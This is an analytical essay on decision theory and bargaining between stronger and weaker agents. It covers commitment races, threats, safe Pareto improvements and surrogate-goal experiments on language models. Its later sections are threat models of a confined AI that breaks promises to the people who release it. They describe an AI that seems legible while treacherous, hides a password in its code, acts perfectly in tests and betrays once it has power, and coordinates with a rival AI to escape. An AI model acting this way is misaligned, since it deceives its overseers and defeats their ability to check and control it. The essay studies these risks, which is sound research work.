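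The difficulty is clearest in a case about an agent and its creator. The creator wants flowers, inspects the agent's code carefully and runs it only if the creator can predict that it will plant them. The agent has some other goal and would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it will choose to plant them. But if the creator gives it axioms about itself or sensory data, it may know that it exists before it chooses, and then it has nothing to gain from planting flowers.

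In the discussion of Demski's proposal, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and settle them at once. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would not be good enough to recognize them. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto answered that extra stages give more protection against learning too much too soon, but leave more of the decision to a stage that knows very little. Demski adds in a later essay that early beliefs would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, and that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs after a short run.

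An agent might instead learn when to decide early by practising on smaller versions of the problem. It could notice that agents do better when they settle certain questions quickly, or when they avoid running programs that the predictor can't follow. This would give it a reason to keep its reasoning simple in just those cases. It might still learn this too late, after it had already computed the prediction.

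Policy selection also fails in a case where no choice of f would help. To learn what its policies lead to, Demski's agent occasionally picks one at random. Suppose the agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. If it crosses during one of these random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing deliberately is safe. But if the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only in random trials, so crossing would lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing leads to 0, and it stops crossing deliberately. As long as f keeps growing, Demski expects the agent to find this proof eventually.

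Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the trouble over timing reflects a general trade-off. An agent can respond better if it lets its acts depend on information, but other agents may exploit that dependence. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, since it can learn anything and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the earlier self must still decide which information should affect the agent's later acts. Agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently, and no rule is right for all of them.

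Another participant suggested a simple rule under which agents would update on the results of their calculations but not on what they observe. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. But they would still take both boxes after simulating a weak predictor, unless they had found a way to commit themselves beforehand. The participant accepted such losses to keep the theory manageable.

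Much less is known about policy selection when both players use it. Demski expects the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma to change dramatically if the players choose their policies at different stages, but does not work out how it would change. A large difference in computing power could easily lead the players to choose at different stages.

### Is it fair to blame the stronger agent?

Some people think Drescher's problem, agent simulates predictor, is an unfair test. No decision theory can do well on every problem, since someone could design a problem that penalizes every agent that doesn't choose the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count a problem as fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition. In the discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair"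 problem*, Chris Leong doubted that Drescher's problem is, because the predictor may fail if the agent's algorithm is too complex. Slepnev agreed that it seemed unfair in spirit.

One reply is to imagine a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's code looks like, and only the policy will matter. The agent's track record makes the problem fair, but in a one-shot problem there is none, so the predictor would have to learn from similar cases instead.

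Dai questioned why fairness should be defined to exclude the problem if some decision theory can solve it without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspected that doing well on it would mean doing badly on other problems. Dai answered that an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever theory suits it. This works only if the agent can recognize the problem before it has computed the prediction, and if the predictor can foresee which theory the agent will apply. The agent therefore still has the difficulty of choosing the right moment. If AI systems are going to face weaker predictors, their designers need to know how the systems will behave, whether or not the problem is fair.

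Another objection is that a predictor can be too weak to be worth taking into account. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box at random, taking one box just throws away $1,000. In the discussion of the smaller number game, readers observed that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. The driver should still swerve, because the rock will behave the same whatever the driver's policy is. Unlike a rock, though, a predictor with little computing power can respond to the agent's policy if the agent settles on a simple one early. With the usual payoffs, the predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time for taking one box to be the better choice.

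A weak predictor may still be reliable in Newcomb's problem, even though a much stronger agent could always compute the prediction and do the opposite. The agent has no reason to do this, because it gets far more when the predictor correctly expects it to take one box.

The human in the number game is harder to classify. If they would write 9 against anyone, the agent can do no better than write 1. If they write 9 only because they expect the agent to give way, a different policy from the agent might have led them to write 5. To tell which case it faces, the agent has to know why the human chose 9, not just that they did.

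### An advantage the stronger agent can remove

The human gets $9 only because the agent gives the best reply to whatever it predicts. One reader of the smaller version of the game asked why the agent wouldn't modify itself to always write 9. Soares and Fallenstein show that even a CDT agent would sometimes change its own decision theory, for example to cooperate with a copy of itself that doesn't exist yet.

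The CDT agent would not make the change once the copy existed, because it could no longer affect the copy. It would also protect itself only against people who study its code after the modification. Anyone who had already obtained the original code could still exploit it, because it would treat their predictions as beyond its influence. An LDT agent would not have this weakness, because it would reason that anyone who studied its original code could foresee the modification.

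The change helps the stronger agent only if the weaker one believes it has happened. Suppose the agent now always writes 9, and the human thinks there is a probability s that it still gives way. Writing 9 is worth 9s to the human, and writing 1 is worth 1. The human should therefore keep writing 9 unless they are more than 8/9 sure that the agent has changed. If they write 9 and it has changed, both get nothing. If the agent always writes 5 instead, the human can get 5 by writing 5 whether or not it has changed, and will do so if they think the probability of a change is above 4/9. An agent therefore has a selfish reason to ask for less if it can't easily show what it will do. If it can prove it will write 9, it has no such reason, because the human's best reply is then to write 1.

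## Commitments, threats and the division of gains

Both players in the number game want a deal and disagree only about who gets what. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), separates bargaining problems like this one from collective action problems, in which everyone would prefer the same alternative but has trouble reaching it together. Programs that read each other's code can solve a collective action problem such as the prisoner's dilemma, but reading code doesn't settle which of several good outcomes to choose when each side prefers a different one. Greater ability may not help either, because the other agent is the obstacle and its ability may be growing too.

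Chicken is the standard example. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs, where daring means driving straight on:

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A dares | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If A thinks B will swerve with probability p, A's expected payoff is 14p − 9 from daring and 1 + 2p from swerving, so A should dare when p is above 5/6. Suppose each driver is 90% sure that the other will swerve. Each correctly calculates an expected payoff of 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving, so both dare and both get −9.

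A difference in material power changes these numbers. If A has a much sturdier car and gets −1 from a crash, daring is worth 6p − 1, and A should dare whenever p is above one half. B can work this out, which gives B more reason to swerve.

### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent makes a commitment when it fixes in advance how it will act, even if it would later prefer to act differently. A commitment can be unconditional, as when a driver in a game of Chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window, or conditional, as when a program cooperates only if its opponent does. Either kind influences another agent only if that agent learns of the commitment and believes it.

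A threat is a commitment to harm another agent unless it meets a demand, through an act the threatener would not otherwise want to perform. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. An offer is a promise of something better than the other agent would have had without the proposal. Alice would be making an offer if she proposed to pay Bob to leave.

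Some unwelcome announcements are warnings rather than threats. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is giving a warning, because repossession would then be in its interest even if the announcement influenced nobody.

The distinction between threats and offers does little to protect a party with much less material power. Suppose an AI could seize all the zinc that people own, at a small loss to itself, and would do so if they had nothing to propose. It then suggests that they hand over nine tenths peacefully and keep the rest. By the definitions above, this is an offer, though it resembles extortion, so a policy of refusing threats would not apply to it.

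### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how agents can come to want to bind themselves as early as possible. The argument concerns "consequentialists", by which Kokotajlo means agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. They are cowards, in Kokotajlo's terms, because they give in to a credible threat when resisting would cost more. They are also bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. Their reasons for haste are as follows:

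1. Such an agent treats any commitment it knows about as fixed and makes the best reply to it.
2. The first agent to commit can therefore steer the other. In Chicken, the driver who throws out the steering wheel gets 5 and the one who sees it happen gets 1.
3. An agent that keeps learning about its opponent may discover a commitment and then have to give way. It can avoid this by committing itself before it looks.
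4. Thinking hard about the opponent can reveal the same thing as looking, so the agent also gains by committing before it has thought very much.

Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it commits, and has little to do with clock time. Quick reasoning can therefore be a handicap, as it was in the number game.

The worst case arises when each side commits without knowing what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check the other's commitment. They could try to prevent this by making each demand lapse if it is incompatible with the other's. But an AI that expects its opponent's demand to lapse has a strong incentive to make a high, unconditional demand.

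A sense of fairness may not help, because there is more than one reasonable standard. Suppose two agents are dividing ten units of energy, and the weaker one has so little machinery that it can use at most five. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each agent receives five units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so the stronger agent receives 6⅔ units and the weaker one 3⅓. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who asks for more than a fair share, one using Nash's standard and the other Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When they meet years later, each takes the other for a bully, and they go to war.

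Both standards also measure gains from what each side would have if talks failed, so two agents could agree completely on what fairness means and still reach a very uneven deal. If the stronger agent could secure six units without an agreement and the weaker one nothing, both standards would divide the remaining four equally, for a final split of eight to two.

People seldom get into fights like these, partly because giving in once invites more bullying later. Kokotajlo doubts that this will restrain AIs as much, because an AI may be able to make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, may more easily convince others that the commitment is real, and may be hard to retaliate against. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to bind herself to a plan she made at that age.

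### What being updateless leaves open

Updateless agents seem able to avoid the commitment race because they can act as if they had committed themselves in time, as the FDT agent does when it pays the driver in Parfit's desert case.

DiGiovanni accepts that an agent could avoid sticking to a demand it made only because it had overlooked an obvious compromise, if it acts as a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. But the conflict over bargaining power remains. When two updateless drivers play Chicken, neither lets its choice depend on what it learns about the other's plans, so they are in the same position as drivers who have to choose simultaneously. If both began 90% sure that the other would swerve, both will dare, even if each has since learned that the other will dare. An agent that updated would have swerved and got 1 instead of −9.

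Soto's trade-off between using information and being exploited through it applies here too. An updateless driver could plan to dare unless its opponent has already committed to daring. This would prevent crashes, but any opponent that learned of the policy could win by committing. If the agent's early beliefs lead it to choose badly, the error is hard to correct, because the agent may have decided to ignore the evidence that would reveal it. The agent might do better to study bargaining in general before learning about particular opponents, but it would then need to judge early which lines of thought are safe to pursue.

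DiGiovanni also expects an updateless agent to have trouble convincing others that it is updateless, because they will assume that it updates on new information, which works well in nearly every other situation.

### Do LDT agents give in to threats?

Some supporters of LDT expect its followers to refuse threats and so receive very few. Suppose Alice would gain $300 if Bob left the market. If Bob gives in with probability c, her threat earns her 300c − 100(1 − c) dollars on average, which is a loss when c is below one quarter. If Alice can predict c and acts on that prediction, she has no reason to threaten Bob in that case.

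Yudkowsky recommends a similar graded response to unfair demands. If an agent considers an even split of $10 fair and the other side demands $6, the agent should accept with a probability just below 5/6. The other side then averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. DiGiovanni calls this approach the Fair Policy. It wastes much less than flat refusal when two honest agents disagree slightly about what is fair.

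The policy does better than always giving in only if enough opponents respond to it. In the version of Chicken above, a driver who treats 3 each as the fair outcome should swerve for a committed opponent with a probability just below 6/7, so that the opponent averages just under 3. But if the opponent would have dared regardless, the driver averages about −0.43, compared with 1 from always swerving. Suppose a share r of opponents will give up daring if they foresee this response, and the rest will dare no matter what. The driver then averages 3r − 0.43(1 − r), which is greater than 1 only if r is above 5/12, or about 42%.

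Deterring a materially stronger opponent is harder. If a crash leaves the opponent with −1, the driver can swerve at most two thirds of the time, and the policy benefits the driver only if more than five eighths of such opponents respond to it. If a crash leaves the opponent with 3 or more, no rate of refusal will deter it, because it does at least as well by daring as by accepting the fair outcome.

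An agent may resolve to refuse high demands, hoping that others will notice and ask for less, or to make high demands, hoping that others will notice and accept. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to assume that opponents will respond to either policy. The agent makes its own policy independent of theirs so that they can't exploit it, and they may do the same for the same reason.

A weaker party might carry out its threat whatever the stronger agent does, perhaps out of anger or because it cannot work out what the stronger agent will do. Such a party is like a car with a rock on its accelerator, and LDT recommends giving in whenever refusing would be worse. But if somebody put the rock there because drivers swerve, a policy of swerving will encourage people to place more rocks, and refusing may be better. People who have cultivated stubbornness to win concessions therefore have a reason to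 make it look natural.

Even if the claim about LDT were right, it would cover only how an agent responds to threats. An LDT agent that doesn't care about people could still threaten them if it predicted that they would give in.

### Would a superintelligence solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that superintelligent agents would not need to hurry to commit. Each could think for a long time, as long as it committed itself before simulating the other and before its own reasoning became too complex for the other to simulate. Both would know that a clash was possible, so both would ask for roughly half.

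A graded punishment would limit the damage if both agents asked for slightly too much. Each agent first destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share its own demand leaves. It then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both ask for 51%, each ends up with 47%. Each point that both demand above 50% lowers each agent's share by three points, so the rule works well only for small disagreements. If both ask for 60%, each is left with 20%.

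Within days, the author noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could avoid some fights by adding an exception to its policy and giving in to opponents that had bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. This would not seem to encourage anyone to make such commitments. But if agents reason this way, those that bind themselves early, without knowing how others will respond, still win. The author still thought the graded rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

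The argument was meant to cover bargaining between superintelligences, not between a superintelligence and humans. The author clarified this after agreeing with a reader's objection that a superintelligence would simply take what it wanted. One of the essay's two deadlines would also pass very early for an AI bargaining with people, because they could no longer simulate its reasoning by the time it had thought carefully about its commitment.

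DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but argues that no decision theory guarantees it. If both sides regret a war, it doesn't follow that either was wrong to risk it. The Fair Policy would settle every dispute only if nearly all capable agents adopted it or responded to it as its users hope. As with superrationality, a shared decision theory would not be enough, because two followers of LDT could still see the situation differently. There is also no single best bargaining method on which all agents should converge, since how well a method works depends on the opponents it is used against. And agents may face high-stakes bargains long before they are superintelligent.

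Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to settle. An agent first proposes the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. If the other side refuses, it proposes 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Both sides do this until their proposals meet. Neither can gain by starting from a greedier idea of fairness, because each concession one side makes also gives the other slightly less.

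DiGiovanni objects that an agent may not want to take part in the procedure. For example, an AI called Clippy, which doesn't share human values, might be confident that Friendly, an AI that does, would back down rather than fight. If Clippy joined the procedure, Friendly would know that a fight was no longer likely and might ask for more, so Clippy would stay out. Friendly could promise to ask for no more than it would have if Clippy had stayed out, but to trust this promise, Clippy would have to verify how Friendly would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

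### Cheaper conflict with the same winners

Agents who can't agree on who should win may still agree to make losing less destructive. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that does this no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. They can therefore accept it even if they disagree completely about who would have won.

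Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with the version of Chicken above. They give B a third option, to concede completely, which leaves A with 8 and B with 0. B would never choose this in the original game, because swerving is always better. The drivers now agree to play a token game. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and they then do what the table prescribes:

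| Written choices | Original payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes, A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes, A pays B 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes, A pays B 4 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |

Each new payoff lies halfway between the old one and 5, so each driver's best choice is the same as before. Daring is still better only when the other driver swerves with a probability above 5/6. If the drivers choose as they would have in the original game, neither can end up worse off. If both dare because each is sure of winning, they lose 2 each instead of 9.

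Improvements of this kind are possible only when the parties can avoid some waste. If one side's gain always equals the other's loss, there is no waste to avoid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who must choose which game two other people will play. The outsider can sometimes show that one game is better for both players without predicting how they would play either game.

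A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that one party can start by itself. Suppose Bob has an AI agent that negotiates for him. He makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat costs her the same $100, and Bob's agent gives in just as often, so she can expect to do equally well. But if the agent refuses and Alice burns her money, Bob loses nothing. Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat, so Bob may need his agent to give in to it slightly more readily than to the old one.

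Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models this surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing a model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Further training worked much better. So did a method in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and responded to the translation in a separate context with no mention of surrogate goals. These two methods worked about equally well, but the second disturbed the model's other behaviour least of the three. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

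Agents could also replace a real war with a simulated one, by bargaining as before and honouring the result of the simulation if talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) takes a related approach, studying programs that renegotiate when their original choices clash. For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting between their users. One time slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its user's favourite slot, no meeting takes place and both users get 0, but programs that renegotiate could fall back on the third slot.

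Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player is willing to renegotiate far enough to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. That minimum is the lowest payoff a player could get in any outcome that wastes nothing, which is 1 in the meeting example. But when two agents divide a fixed amount, giving everything to one agent also wastes nothing, so the guaranteed minimum for each is zero. The guarantee then protects a weaker agent from a ruinous war, but that agent may do no better than if it had surrendered.

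Less harmful conflict could also tempt agents to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to accept a safe improvement only if their counterpart won't demand more as a result.

### Who has to be able to check whom

Each party must be able to check whatever its own decision relies on, but the parties don't need to be equally good at verification. What each must check depends on the scheme. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that both players can read each other's programs exactly, including how each would have responded to a different opponent, but people could not read an advanced AI's program this way.

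The side making a threat has the greater need to verify that the other side's surrogate goal is real. If a powerful AI threatens an agent that acts for people, the AI's superior ability to inspect that agent helps both sides, because the AI can confirm the goal. If people threaten the AI, they must do the verifying, and the AI could pretend to dread some harmless event so that they threaten it with that instead of with something it wants to avoid.

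Token games require the least insight. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), players need only be able to tell afterwards whether everyone did what the token game required, and courts or a concern for reputation can punish those who did not. This would suit people who can't read an AI's code. But detecting a broken promise is useful only if someone can act on it. In three of the four outcomes in the table, B concedes, and A then holds 8 and owes B between 3 and 5. If A is strong enough to ignore both courts and reputation, it can keep all 8, leaving B with 0, which is less than the 1 B could have had by swerving in the original game.

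## Whether a weaker agent can make its choice depend on a stronger one's

If a stronger agent can ignore courts and reputation, the weaker one gains nothing by discovering afterwards that the stronger one broke a promise. The weaker agent has to know whether the stronger one will keep its word while the weaker agent still has something to withhold. People who have built an AI that could become superintelligent are in this position as long as they can confine it, since they can no longer stop it once they release it.

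Some people hope that an AI that follows LDT would reward them for releasing it. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that LDT gives them no reason to expect this.

### Why an LDT agent might give people nothing

Soares's argument has three premises:

1. An LDT agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants.
2. Cooperating gets it more only if the other party's choice depends on its own.
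3. People deciding whether to release an AI can't tell whether it would keep a bargain, so their choice doesn't depend on whether it would.

It follows that an AI which cares only about its own goals has nothing to gain by keeping the bargain.

The first premise is close to a definition. Soares imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It cooperates with another LDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma because doing so gets it more paperclips, not because it likes agents that reason as it does. An AI could also care about people, but then it would treat them well because of its goals, not its decision theory.

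To illustrate the second premise, Soares changes Newcomb's problem so that the first box holds $1 million whatever the agent does. An LDT agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. For the same reason, it defects against an unconditional cooperator, unless it expects to meet enough other agents that would punish it for defecting. The other party's choice has to respond at least a little to the agent's, but the other party doesn't have to predict the agent well.

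Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise, which is a claim about people's abilities. Soares describes people who look over an AI's code without really understanding it and guess that there is a 50% chance it would give them half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than they could expect from the next AI, so they release it. But they would have released any AI that looked the same to them, including one that planned to keep everything. An AI that understands this has no reason to give them anything, so their 50% estimate was far too high.

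People may not get to make this choice. Soares expects that an institution would release the AI because a competitor was close behind, or that the AI would break out. In either case, whether the AI went free wouldn't depend on what it intended to do for anyone.

LDT is still more promising here than its rivals. As in Parfit's desert case, a freed AI that followed CDT or EDT would see nothing to gain by rewarding the people who freed it. An LDT agent would consider what people would have done if its decision procedure had produced a different answer, but Soares thinks they would nearly always have acted the same way.

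### How large a share people could ask for

A short calculation shows how much the third premise matters. Suppose that people ask an AI to promise them a share s of everything it will control after its release, and that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount. Call the AI faithful if it would pay and treacherous if it would keep everything. People release it with probability r1 if it is faithful and r0 if it is treacherous. Counting everything it could control as 1, the AI expects r1(1 − s) if it is faithful and r0 if it is treacherous. Being faithful is therefore worthwhile only if

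s < 1 − r0/r1.

If r1 is 0.6 and r0 is 0.3, the limit on the share is one half. An AI that promises 40% and hands it over expects 0.36, which is more than the 0.3 it expects from treachery. If people ask for 60%, it expects only 0.24 from being faithful, so it will be treacherous. If r1 and r0 are equal, the limit is zero, and the AI expects more from treachery than from handing over even a small share.

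| Release if faithful (r1) | Release if treacherous (r0) | Limit on the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | about 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.006 | 0.003 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

The last two rows show that if people cannot tell the two kinds of AI apart, releasing only one in a thousand gives the AI no more reason to be faithful than releasing every AI they build.

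The limit falls if the AI can still expect something when people refuse to release it. If it expects a fraction v of everything, perhaps because it might escape later, the condition becomes s < (1 − v)(1 − r0/r1). A reader of Soares's essay suggested that a rival AI could offer such an alternative. If people demand half the universe, the AI could arrange to stay confined while a rival at another laboratory gets out, in return for three quarters of the rival's gains. With v at three quarters, r1 at 0.6 and r0 at 0.3, people could ask for no more than an eighth. This assumes that the two AIs can trust each other, which may be easier for them than for people.

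A similar condition applies to dealings between people. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) consider someone who intends to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and wonders whether to defect instead. The player believes that, with probability α, the other person would notice the change and defect too. Otherwise, the player expects the other person to cooperate with probability β. If the player gives up c by cooperating and gains b from the other's cooperation, the player should cooperate when αβb is greater than c. With the standard payoffs, b is 2 and c is 1, so αβ has to be above one half.

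The AI's problem fits this formula. Release is worth 1 to the AI, so b is 1, and β is r1. The AI gives up s only if people release it, so c, the amount it expects to give up, is r1 × s. The condition then reduces to α > s, where α is the chance that people who would have released a faithful AI would have caught a treacherous one. If they would catch a treacherous one a fifth of the time, they can ask for a little less than a fifth of what release is worth to the AI.

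A low chance of detection can support more cooperation if the punishment is severe. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) gives an example in which two companies each believe that a plan to defect has a small chance of leaking and that a leak would bring harsh punishment, so neither defects. People can punish a confined AI by refusing to release it, but anything harsher would be a threat, and an LDT agent might refuse to give in to threats.

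Capraro and Halpern use translucency to explain why people often cooperate with strangers in anonymous experiments, where nobody can see their intentions. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where others can pick up on their plans. They also cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. A person may therefore cooperate because they think they are easier to read than they are. A very capable AI that knew how well people could read it would not make this mistake.

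### An AI that knows how people inspected it

A particular AI may have no reason to be faithful even if people release faithful AIs more often than treacherous ones. Soares points out that its reason depends on whether people would have refused to release it, with all its actual code, if that code implied betrayal. Once free, the AI could study how they reached their decision. If they had checked the wrong things, it could be almost certain that they would have released it even if its code implied betrayal.

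Suppose half of all inspections examine the part of the AI that determines whether it will pay, and always detect treachery. The other half examine something irrelevant and approve every AI. Then r1 is 1 and r0 is one half. A demand for 40% appears safe, because the AI keeps 60% on average if it always pays and 50% if it never does. But an AI that can distinguish the two kinds of inspection could plan to pay only after a competent one. If competent inspectors care only about how the AI will treat them, they will release it too. The AI then keeps 80% on average, and people receive 20% instead of the 40% they asked for.

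Competent inspectors can prevent this by refusing to release an AI that would cheat careless ones. Only careless inspectors would then release an AI with the conditional plan, so the AI would do better by always paying. Like PrudentBot, the competent inspectors have to consider how the other agent would treat someone else.

Soares gives a similar example in which an AI hides a password in a part of its code that people don't understand. The AI cooperates with anyone who can find the password and defects against everyone else. A superintelligence from elsewhere could find the password and make a reliable bargain with the AI. People would notice only that they understood most of the code and that it seemed to belong to an LDT agent.

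### The incentive to seem legible

If people would release only an AI whose intentions they could verify, a selfish AI would have a reason to make itself legible. Soares accepts this but argues that it would have an even stronger reason to merely appear legible. If successful deception raised r0 from 0.3 to 0.5, with r1 still at 0.6, the most that people could ask for would fall from half to a sixth. Deception might even raise r0 above r1, because a treacherous AI can say whatever is most persuasive, while an honest one may have to admit that it isn't sure how it will behave when it is much more capable.

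Talking with the AI may therefore do more harm than good. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI could offer people tools for interpreting its inner workings, but they would have no way to tell whether the tools were sound. A young AI may also sincerely promise to pay and be mistaken about what it will want once it becomes a superintelligence, so to rely on the promise, people would need to predict the decisions of a mind that doesn't exist yet.

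The same page compares the AI to a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, and the salesman asks $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should take the offer if more than 80% of the cars for sale work. But if the salesman can see that this buyer knows nothing about cars, he can bring out a broken one, while a mechanic, who could spot a broken car, gets an honest deal. Knowing that most cars work protects the buyer only if the salesman doesn't choose which car to show.

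Failing to make a deal can hurt the AI as well. The page describes a laboratory whose AI has not yet matured, while a reckless competitor is two months away from building another AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The laboratory and its AI would both be better off with a bargain that the AI kept. But even an AI that could bind itself could not prove to people that it had. If people insist on proof, they never release the AI and neither side gains anything, but if they release it without proof, it has no reason to keep its word.

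### Changes that the other player can't see

A player has what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations if it could always replace its program with one that makes any move it likes and looks the same to the other player. They proved, in the theorem mentioned earlier, that if both players can do this, reading each other's code gives them no advantage over playing the original game.

The proof considers one player at a time. The other player's program can respond only to what it observes, so an undetectable change by the first player does not affect its move. The first player can therefore switch to the best reply to that move. In an equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so the first player must already be making its best reply. If both players have undetectable deviations, each is making its best reply to the other, so their moves form a Nash equilibrium.

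The half of the proof that concerns a single player applies when a stronger agent can make undetectable changes and a weaker one can't. In a prisoner's dilemma, the stronger agent's best reply is always to defect, so it defects in every equilibrium of this kind. The weaker agent can get at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects, so it defects too rather than accept the 0 it would get by cooperating. Because the stronger agent can hide its intentions, it misses out on the gains from cooperation, even if it can read every line of the weaker agent's code.

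In the release problem, if a treacherous AI's deviations are undetectable, it looks exactly like a faithful one, so r0 equals r1 and no bargain works. Testing an AI's behaviour doesn't help if it can distinguish the tests from the real situation. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player observed only on certain test inputs can change its behaviour undetectably on any other input. For example, an AI could behave perfectly in every test and betray people as soon as it had real power.

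### When players can see a little

The theorem covers only players who can conceal any change. In the experiments described earlier, eight programs received only the probability of facing each opponent, and the more cautious programs needed more information before they could cooperate.

The change was sudden at every level of caution above zero that Duclaux and colleagues tested. No equilibrium was fully cooperative just below the threshold, but one appeared at the threshold, and every simulated population reached it. Populations below the threshold nearly always ended up defecting, though in a few narrow ranges they cycled without settling. Programs that required a probability of 50% needed only half as much information when the signals compared the text of the code as when they compared how programs behaved.

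A version of FairBot that acts on probabilities rather than certainty can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one of the few that it expected not to meet. The thresholds depend on these eight programs and on both players having equally good information, so they can't be used to work out how well people would need to understand an AI.

The results suggest that cooperation doesn't require perfect insight, which is one reply to Soares. In the release calculation, any r0 below r1 gives an LDT agent a reason to pay something. Better insight helps gradually there because people can adjust what they ask for. If they always insisted on half, with r1 at 0.6, the AI's best plan would change abruptly from treachery to payment once r0 fell below 0.3. The payoffs in the programs' prisoner's dilemma are also fixed.

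But people would have to know how good their insight was, since an AI has no reason to give them anything if they ask for more than the limit. Suppose that r1 is 0.6, and that people think r0 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 0.6, while the AI knows its exact value. If they ask for half, the AI has a 50% chance of being faithful, and they have a 30% chance of releasing a faithful AI and a 22.5% chance of releasing a treacherous one. If they ask for a tenth, their chances of releasing a faithful or a treacherous AI become 54% and about 6%. People who fear betrayal should therefore ask for much less than half, though even a 6% chance of disaster is high.

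### Does checking a bargain mean solving alignment?

Soares also argues that anyone able to verify that an AI will do good things because of a bargain should be able to recognise one that will do them unconditionally, since that is a simpler property. They could then build an aligned AI, one whose own goals match what people want, instead of giving up half the universe in a bargain.

They would also need to specify what they wanted in return. Soares imagines people asking an AI to make diamonds and explaining that these consist of carbon atoms in a tetrahedral pattern. That description is still too vague if the AI doesn't use human concepts and isn't trying to help. "A good future" would be much harder to define. A superintelligence may know what people meant, as one reader objected, but they would still have to confirm that it had committed to that and not to something easier to provide.

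People might be able to check an AI without being able to build one themselves. Soares proposes having a captive AI do the building. People would keep it switched off unless it produced the code for a new AI that they could verify would use 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and the rest for human purposes. If it refused, they could try another. A reader replied that all the AIs people might build could have a policy of refusing such terms, in the hope that whichever one people eventually accepted would get half. Even people who can verify AIs perfectly might therefore have to bargain, and their bargaining position would depend on how long they could wait.

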